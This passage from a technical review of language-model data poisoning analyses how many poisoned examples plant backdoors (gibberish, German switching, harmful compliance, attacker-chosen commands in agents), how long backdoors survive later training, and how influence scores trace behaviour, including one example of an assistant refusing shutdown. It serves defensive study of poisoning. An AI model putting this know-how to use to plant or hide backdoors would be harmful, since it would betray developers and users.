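Attack success rates depend on choices that vary between papers, including the number of test texts. Nearly all of Yavuz and Gursoy's rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that they tested about 33 texts. At that size, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 6 points for Dai and Chen's 300 texts and 3 points for the 912 in *BITE*. Even a measured rate of 100 per cent on 33 texts is compatible with a true rate of 91 per cent. The difference between 0 and 100 per cent in Yavuz and Gursoy's study is far too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences may be.

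Experimenters must also choose which version of the model to test. Gupta, Yan and Ren saved the model at several points in training and kept the version with the best accuracy on clean development data, as a careful developer might. Because they did not select for the backdoor's strength, the backdoor may be weaker or stronger in that version than at the end of training. Gan and colleagues instead tuned the learning rate to make their attack succeed, while limiting the loss of clean accuracy. Their result is closer to a best case for the attacker, who would not normally control the victim's learning rate.

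Papers define the poison rate in different ways. Suppose a paper reports a rate of 10 per cent for a balanced training set of 10,000 reviews. That means 1,000 poisoned reviews if the attacker alters existing ones, but if the attacker adds 1,000 new ones, they make up 9.1 per cent of the final set. *Kallima* (2022) counts the rate within the target class only, which would mean 500 poisoned reviews. In *BadNL*, a rate of 100 per cent means adding a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the final set is poisoned.

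Even when papers define the poisoning rate in the same way, the same rate can mean different numbers of poisoned texts. One per cent of SST-2 is 69 texts in *BITE*, which used only the 6,920 full sentences, but 606 in Gupta and Krishna's experiments, which also used phrases. Readers need both figures to work out whether the count or the rate determines an attack's success.

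## Poisoning across model size: does the number or the share of bad examples matter?

Classifier papers usually report the poison rate in a dataset of fixed size, as *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) does. Doubling the number of poisoned examples then also doubles their share, so the experiment cannot show which of the two determines the attack's success. Dai and Chen needed about 200 poisoned reviews per 10,000 clean ones to backdoor an LSTM reliably. With a million clean reviews, an attacker might need 200 poisoned reviews if the number matters, or 20,000 if the share does.

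The same problem affects recent work on larger classifiers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier begins to work occasionally at a poison rate of 2.7 per cent. The figure comes from a single dataset, so the threshold could equally be given as a number of poisoned examples. To separate the effects of number and share, researchers have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and change the amount of clean data.

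### A model with one weight

A simple invented model shows why either answer is possible. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a text a fixed score $b$ for "positive", and a trigger adds a weight $w$ to that score. Of $n$ training texts, $k$ carry the trigger and the label "negative", and no clean text contains the trigger. Training with the average logistic loss and a penalty on the weight minimises

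$$\frac{k}{n}\log\left(1+e^{\,b+w}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

At the minimum, $\frac{k}{n}\,\sigma(b+w) = -\lambda w$. The trigger reverses the label once $w$ falls below $-b$. At that point $\sigma(b+w)$ is one half, so the attacker needs more than

$$k = 2\lambda b n$$

poisoned texts. If the penalty $\lambda$ stays the same as the dataset grows, the required count grows in proportion to $n$, and the rate is what matters. If $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/n$, the required count is constant. Software that adds a fixed penalty to the total loss instead of the average, as scikit-learn's logistic regression does, has this effect.

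Another way to train the classifier is to go through the data once, without a penalty, taking a small step after each text. Clean texts don't contain the trigger, so they don't change its weight, and each poisoned text lowers that weight by the step size times the training error. The attacker needs about $(b+1-e^{-b})/\eta$ poisoned texts, where $\eta$ is the step size, however many clean texts there are.

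Clean texts do matter if some of them contain the trigger. If $m$ positive texts contain it, the threshold in the penalised model becomes $m + 2\lambda b n$, and $m$ normally grows with the dataset. The table gives the number of poisoned texts needed for $b = 3$.

| Training recipe | 10,000 texts | 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 60 | 600 |
| Shrinking penalty, $\lambda = 10/n$ | 60 | 60 |
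| One pass, no penalty, $\eta = 0.05$ | 79 | 79 |
| Shrinking penalty, trigger in 0.1% of texts | 70 | 160 |

So whether count or rate matters depends on the training recipe and the choice of trigger. Developers usually pretrain language models in roughly one pass, and an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs naturally. Both make the count more likely to matter, but clean and poisoned texts share millions of weights in a real network, so only an experiment can settle the question.

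### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the largest such experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. For each size, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, so the largest models had 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that ratio. For each pairing of size and ratio, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

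The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. Success is hard to express as a share of wrong labels here, so Souly and colleagues used perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token $x_t$ after the preceding ones, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of even choices among 50 tokens. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random text a very high one. They let each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

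With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while with 100 the attack always failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success had depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents to match the smallest.

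The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training. At the same fraction of a run, all the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The curves for 500 poisoned documents overlapped throughout training.

The experiment tested only three counts, so a "near-constant" threshold could still have risen from just over 100 to just under 250 without changing which attacks succeeded. Model size and clean data also increased together in the main comparison. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data reduce this concern, because they varied the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size and gave similar results.

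Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, adding poisoned texts to create a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent and recorded the attack success rate during training. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned texts had similar success rates, even when they had seen different amounts of clean data.

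The model needed more poisoned texts when many of them shared a batch (the group of texts used in one training step), so the count alone did not fully explain the results. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned texts. In another test, they trained three Pythia checkpoints, from early, middle and late in pretraining, on batches made entirely of poisoned texts. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the last checkpoint had seen about four times as much clean text as the first.

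In the classifier experiments, a few hundred poisoned examples were also enough to plant a backdoor in an LSTM or a BERT, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The poisoned Pythia similarly scored within about one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. The finding that the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the size of the corpus is new, because the classifier experiments had not kept that number fixed while adding clean data.

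### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Varying the amount of clean data widely takes less compute in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent once there were between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned examples needed therefore fell from between 5 and 9 per cent of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

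They also searched for a formula that fitted these results. For GPT-3.5, it was

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^k}$$

which implies that the required count grows only as $\log\log n$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count needed for 80 per cent success by about 17 per cent. The formula as printed puts that count at only 32 to 37, perhaps because of rounding in the 0.9, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the number. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data or the permitted operations can produce a different formula.

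The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The one-pass recipe above also predicts a fall, but a larger one. The count is therefore "near-constant" only for a given training recipe and target behaviour.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, reached a similar conclusion with a different behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to take an unwanted extra action when a trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. Successful installation became common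 from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The success rate showed no steady trend as the share of poisoned examples increased.

Their clean data covered only a fourfold range, so this is a narrower test than the one on GPT-3.5. Outcomes near the threshold can be very unpredictable. In one setting, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent, with almost identical training losses.

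Clean data taught the model to limit the backdoor behaviour to inputs with the trigger, though it did not stop the model from learning the behaviour. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on no more than 2 per cent of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

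In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data made a fixed set of poison more effective. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for prompts containing the name Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, but it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 per cent of the time.

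Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training was not the reason. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all of it was. Success still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has one weight for the task (writing lists of numbers) and one for the trigger. In this model, the share of the behaviour that transfers to a new prompt containing the trigger is

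$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express the penalties on the task and trigger weights as numbers of extra examples. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 0.76.

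A penalty worth a fixed number of examples is the same as one that shrinks as $1/n$ in the one-weight model. But the one-weight model fixes $b$, the score without the trigger, whereas in the regression, poison alone can change the task weight instead of the trigger weight. Clean examples of the same task rule this out, so only the trigger can explain the behaviour.

The effect therefore depends on the type of clean data. In the German experiment, the success rate was zero when general instruction data replaced the clean lists. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues always included one refused harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned request, and varied only the harmless data. Their finding that clean data made little difference may therefore not apply to the refusals, which provide the contrast with the poisoned requests.

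Clarke and colleagues found the effect in a small classifier too. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch raised the attack's success rate on patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. On patched digits from 0 to 4, the attack nearly always worked with or without the clean data. A standard backdoor test uses inputs like the poisoned ones, so it would have missed the change.

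### Evidence that the share matters

Research on memorisation, by contrast, suggests that the share matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each text up to 256 times. At the same number of repeats, models with 8 billion parameters memorised the texts less well from the larger set, where the texts made up a smaller share of the data.

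One possible reason is that the passages consist of ordinary words, so much of the other training text affects the same predictions. Little other text affects the predictions that follow a rare trigger, and in the one-weight model no clean text contains the trigger at all. Another possible reason is that the measurements differ. Memorisation rises gradually with repetition, while 250 documents may be so far above the number needed to produce gibberish that some dilution makes no visible difference. No experiment has inserted both kinds of text into the same corpora, so neither explanation is certain.

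In theory, the share of poisoned examples also matters. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when a share $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. The required strength scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a linear classifier, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for a model that can learn a new feature to detect the trigger. If the clean data grows a hundredfold while the amount of poison stays fixed, the trigger must be about 10 times as strong for the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong for the model that can learn the feature. In both cases, a small share of poison has almost no effect on clean accuracy.

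Seddik and Seddik present this as a counterpart to the near-constant count. It explains why a linear classifier could exaggerate the protection that clean data gives a neural network. But the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it gives no absolute count. Their experiments used synthetic data and images.

When the harm is a general loss of quality, the share is the more natural measure, because corrupted text competes with clean text over the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares $\epsilon$ of poisoned data and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed a power law, $C\epsilon^a$. They prove that $a$ should generally be 2 if the loss is smooth and training reaches a well-defined minimum, since the parameters then move in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the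 loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time, so a curve fitted to a small model may mispredict the damage to a larger one. Each comparison used a fixed number of tokens, so these runs did not separate the effect of number from that of share either.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Most fine-tuning studies have found larger language models more vulnerable to the same poisoned data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million parameters. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found the same trend in most of the model families it tested but the reverse in Google's Gemma-2, so size alone does not reliably predict vulnerability.

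Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison for pretraining in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, so the number and share of bad examples were the same for each size. They then used only clean data to train the models to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished system run a command chosen by the attacker. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the system ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

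| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the baseline was zero. The classifier experiments showed little sign of this trend, since BERT-Base and BERT-Large had almost the same attack success rates in *BITE*. But those two models differ only threefold in size, and the attacker only wanted to cause a wrong label.

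If larger models are easier to poison, this could offset any dilution by their larger training sets. The near-constant threshold that Souly and colleagues found might then result partly from a balance between the two effects, and it might not hold for a developer who uses much more data per parameter.

### Persistence through later training

Researchers usually measure a classifier's backdoor immediately after training on the poison, but language models often go through several more training stages, any of which could weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia for at least another 1,700 steps on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. The success rate had started out nearly perfect for every mixture. In one test, the model also became less likely to respond to strings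 that resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

Clean texts can weaken a backdoor even if they don't contain the trigger. In the one-weight model with a penalty of 0.001 and a step size of 0.05, each clean text shrinks the trigger's weight slightly. After 10,000 clean texts, the weight has lost 39 per cent of its size, and after 100,000 it is almost zero. Llama behaved broadly similarly when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, with 100,000 later clean examples reducing the attack success rate to nearly zero.

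Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. On GPT-3.5, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate below 30 per cent, and 2,000 such examples brought Pythia's close to zero. A developer can do this only after guessing what the backdoor does.

In some later experiments, clean training that did not target the poisoned behaviour has been much less effective at removing it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned models trained to reason step by step. Clean fine-tuning afterwards lowered the attack success rate only from 81 to 80 per cent. In another model, two rounds of training on preferred and rejected answers lowered it from 60 to 51 per cent.

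The pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues also survived later training. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, its success rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The fading in Pythia and Llama is consistent with this result, because the behaviour, the amount of poison and the later training all differed. Clean training therefore does not always remove what a model learned from poisoned pretraining data.

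### More complex behaviour

A backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, so classifier experiments cannot show how much poison a more complex behaviour requires. Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the pretraining study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of bad examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow, but limits this finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

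Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on their 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack worked on 20.0 per cent of prompts in the run they used for comparison. At 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4 per cent. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish. A similar volume of poison was far less effective on this model, but the model had also gone through three stages of clean training before the test.

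The results at low poisoning rates come from one seed per rate. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, attack success was lower still, at 0.8 per cent. Every run used 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, as in the classifier papers. These runs therefore cannot show whether a corpus ten times larger would need the same number of poisoned documents or ten times as many.

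## Influence across model size: what holds for language models

Researchers can check for a backdoor in a large language model by training that model once. Measuring influence takes at least one more training run for each change to the data, so researchers often train a small proxy model and assume that the large one would respond the same way. Experiments on language models support this assumption for whole sources of data. There is less evidence for single examples, and direct tests of influence scores on language models have had mixed results.

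### Small language models as proxies

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from automatic methods for selecting useful text. They measured each model's loss on six test sets, then checked whether the training sets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

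Smaller models' losses generally tracked the largest model's, even when the smaller models were trained with far less compute. Each model saw a number of tokens proportional to its parameter count, so compute scaled roughly with the square of that count. The 57-million-parameter model had 13 times fewer parameters than the largest and used 175 times less compute, but its losses closely tracked the largest model's. The 40-million-parameter model used 370 times less compute than the largest. Its losses tracked the largest model's well on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

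A small model can be an informative proxy even on a task it does poorly. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, some of the small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses correlated highly with the largest model's. Loss can fall as a model gives the right ending more probability, even if it still prefers a wrong one. Anyone using a small model as a proxy should therefore compare losses as well as accuracy.

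This result concerns replacing one whole data source with another, which changes nearly every training text. Two models could both do better when trained on Wikipedia than on another source, yet differ in which articles matter and in how the switch affects particular test texts. When Khaddaj and colleagues compared losses on single test texts, the 57-million-parameter model's losses tracked the largest model's on the great majority of HellaSwag items but tracked them less well on SQuAD.

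Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers to study the influence of single training examples. They computed TRAK scores on networks of different widths and tested the scores' predictions on the largest network. On ImageNet, TRAK scores from the largest network itself reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.21, and those from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller reached at least 0.19. Using a proxy therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was low even without one. Khaddaj and colleagues note that better attribution methods might depend more on the size of the proxy.

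In a more relevant language experiment, they used proxies with at least 125 million parameters to score candidate training texts, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the highest-scoring ones. This always worked better than choosing texts at random, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's compute. Proxies therefore seem to have a much narrower useful range for choosing texts than for comparing sources. But this experiment tested a large selection of texts together, and its proxies were language models with the same training objective as the large model, so it doesn't directly support using a spam filter as a proxy for a chatbot.

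### Influential texts in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to compute influence scores for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and their results suggest caution about using small models as proxies for large ones. In one test conversation, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential pretraining texts all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the conversation but had a similar theme. The most influential was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks the crew to stay.

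If these scores are right, an investigator using a small model could pick out the wrong texts even where the model's average loss is a good guide. However, Grosse and colleagues checked their calculations against the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining, so the difference they found between model sizes is in scores, not measured effects. They also searched only part of the pretraining data and scored only the feed-forward layers.

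They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so deleting the few most influential ones would probably change little. Influence scores dropped to almost zero when a training text contained the key phrases in the opposite order from the test text, an effect that a bag-of-words classifier could not have revealed because it ignores word order.

### Do the scores find the expected examples?

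Much of the later work aimed to compute influence scores with less computation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether the scores worked. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, on small datasets containing distinct groups, such as harmful and harmless answers. For each test text, they checked whether the training example with the highest score came from the expected group.

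They tested gradient similarity and two estimates of the influence function, LiSSA and a faster method called DataInf. For comparison, they used feature similarity, which only compares the model's internal representations of two texts. For Llama-2, the table gives the percentage of test texts whose top example came from the expected group.

| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Feature similarity |
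|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, half of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Five emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Ten grammatical changes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

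The emotion task is ordinary text classification, in which the model names the emotion in a sentence. If the five emotions were equally common, choosing a training example at random would score 20 per cent, so the influence scores were only slightly better than chance.

When harmful answers made up 8 per cent of the data, two of the methods did far worse than chance, so something must have caused them to rank harmless examples above harmful ones. The cause may be the problem that Hammoudeh and Lowd found with planted poison, where a model fits the responsible examples so well that their gradients almost vanish. Li and colleagues did not test scores that correct for gradient length, so their results do not rule out that simple remedy.

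Their second measure gives less dramatic results. Among the 20 examples with the highest gradient-similarity scores, the harmful share fell from 65 to 13 per cent as harmful data became rarer. But the share expected by chance also fell, from 50 to 8 per cent, so the scores did no worse relative to chance. With feature similarity, the harmful share fell from 98 to 51 per cent on Llama-2 and from 98 to 16 per cent on Mistral.

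A larger problem is that Li and colleagues assumed which examples were influential. A model that learns to tell joy from anger learns from examples of both, so the most influential example for a joyful sentence could well be an angry one. Feature similarity also has an advantage because it measures the kind of resemblance that defined the groups. When Li and colleagues trained new models on the examples each method selected, those chosen by feature similarity produced better models on emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. Feature similarity was therefore better for choosing training data, but this does not show that it predicts the effect of removing an example.

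### Influence as a statistical test

A score from one training run may also be due to chance. *f-INE* addresses this by defining influence as a test against training randomness. Suppose removing one review always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Both removals have the same average effect, so the average alone can't settle which review matters more. But someone who retrains only once is sure to gain from the first removal and will probably gain nothing from the second.

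The paper instead asks how easily an observer could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. If the observer's test has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and a miss rate of $\beta$, the influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A test with 16 per cent false alarms and 50 per cent misses gives a $\mu$ of about 1, which means that the two groups of models lie about one standard deviation apart. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The method instead compares gradient similarities at many checkpoints, using batches with and without the example.

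The researchers tested the method on a language model by adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned model gave 40 per cent more negative responses about Biden and 60 per cent more about abortion than a model trained on clean data. The method placed more than 60 per cent of the Biden instructions in the top fifth of its ranking. LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, placed 44 per cent there, and a random ranking would have placed 20 per cent.

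The scores also varied 64 per cent less across three training runs than those of LESS, so they are more repeatable, though not necessarily more accurate. Each score uses whichever detection threshold gives the largest value, which helps find examples that matter at only a few checkpoints but could also give high scores to chance outliers.

### Do the scores predict what training does?

Deng and colleagues tested such predictions by leaving an example out of a single training step, repeating all the other steps exactly as before and measuring the change in the final loss. Replaying the run this way avoids most of the noise from random seeds. The table gives the rank correlations between these changes and their method's predictions for the AdamW optimiser, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

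| Model and data | Highest learning rate | Lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.28 | 0.67 |

GPT-2 had the highest correlations in the table, so the scores were not worse on every language model, and the learning rate mattered much more for the tiny digit classifiers than for GPT-2. Size alone therefore does not make influence impossible to predict. The ranges of learning rates differed between models, though, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The experiment also tested only the effect of leaving a text out of one step of a recorded run, which is not the same as training a new model without it.

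### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out full fine-tuning runs with altered data to study abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on the probability of suitable abstentions to 300 questions. They then took the 1,600 examples scored most helpful and the 1,600 scored most harmful, and tried three changes to each group: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions and rewriting the answers. They did this for four models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting each model's runs from the same base model and keeping the data in the same order.

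Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither worked reliably better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes the model moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Increasing the weight further or changing more examples did not help. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of these changes, so they clearly failed in practice here.

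Replacing the selected answers with abstentions worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after this change.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
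| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the answers to encourage a reply had the opposite effect, and changing more examples made both effects stronger. The models also started to abstain on some answerable questions. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 per cent when the harmful examples were rewritten.

The "great" example from logistic regression suggests one reason why rewriting an example has a much larger effect than removing it. The model already fits a positive review well, so removing the review lowers the weight by only 0.013. Relabelling it as negative lowers the weight by 0.061, nearly five times as much, because the new label contradicts what the model learned. An influence function can predict both changes, but a ranking based on the original labels predicts only the effect of removal.

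Rewriting also does not require the scores to have the right sign. Examples from both ends of the ranking were good targets, and on OLMo2-1B a ranking that ignored the sign did almost as well. Many of the selected examples involved questions with no good answer. The scores therefore seem to have identified relevant examples without correctly predicting the effect of removing them.

Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they studied refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The original model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Deleting the helpful or the harmful examples left the score at about 0.83. Rewriting the helpful examples to encourage compliance cut it to 0.42, while rewriting random examples cut it to 0.63.

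They also provide some direct evidence that rankings transfer between language models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5 per cent of their 1,600 most helpful examples and 49.5 per cent of their most harmful ones, against 2.5 per cent expected by chance. In the three larger models, rewriting the examples that OLMo2-1B selected was generally still more effective than rewriting random ones, though the size of the effect varied. A small language model may thus be useful for finding examples to rewrite, even if neither its scores nor the larger model's predict the effect of deleting examples.

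Deletion has worked in a different setting. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining substantially reduced this behaviour on all four datasets. The bad behaviour here came from a large, distinctive group of examples in the fine-tuning data itself.

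### Editing influential examples

An attacker could also use influence functions to choose which training examples to edit. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, tested this on a small image classifier by altering 100 of its 45,000 training images. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose in all 2,000 trials, by an average of 23 percentage points. The chosen class was the classifier's top answer in 37 per cent of trials, up from 10 per cent.

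The effect was much weaker on a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. After edits to 100 stories, the model usually gave more probability to the target word, such as "cat" where it should have predicted "bee". But its top prediction changed at only about 0.1 per cent of positions. This model is smaller than BERT, so its size cannot explain the weak result. The edits made up a smaller share of the data, and text cannot be changed in tiny continuous steps as pixels can.

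Even the success on images depended on a short final stage of training, since the effect shrank when Rosser and colleagues retrained the classifier for longer. They conclude there is no good evidence that these attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found their near-constant count of about 250 documents using texts that openly demonstrate a backdoor, so it does not apply to edits of this kind.

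### Why influence scores may fail on language models

Several explanations fit these results, and more than one may be correct. A small classifier can reproduce some of them under controlled conditions but not others.

#### Pretraining already supplies the behaviour

Li and colleagues found that including 20 harmful examples among about 250 raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 complied with from 0.24 to 90 per cent. Twenty examples could hardly have taught the model how to fulfil hundreds of other requests, so most of the knowledge must have come from pretraining, and the fine-tuning examples led the model to use it. Influence scores for the fine-tuning data may therefore identify which examples triggered a behaviour, but they cannot show where the model learned it.

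This matters most if many ordinary examples can bring out the same behaviour. Suppose 20,000 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples each encourage a confident style of answer. Even if the ranking were perfect, deleting the 1,600 examples with the highest scores would leave 92 per cent of those 20,000, so the behaviour would hardly change. This might explain why deletion did so little in the abstention experiment but worked when Kowal and colleagues removed data that had itself taught the model to misbehave. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and doing so would require control over the pretraining data too.

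A logistic regression that starts from zero cannot reproduce this problem, because it learns only from the training set under study. A fine-tuned BERT reproduces it only in part. BERT learned a great deal about language in pretraining, but its output layer is new and has to learn from the fine-tuning examples which label to assign. Deletion may therefore work better on BERT than on a chatbot. To imitate the chatbot's situation, a researcher could train BERT on one set of labelled reviews, fine-tune it on a second set, and score only the second set.

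#### Loss on one answer is a poor stand-in for behaviour

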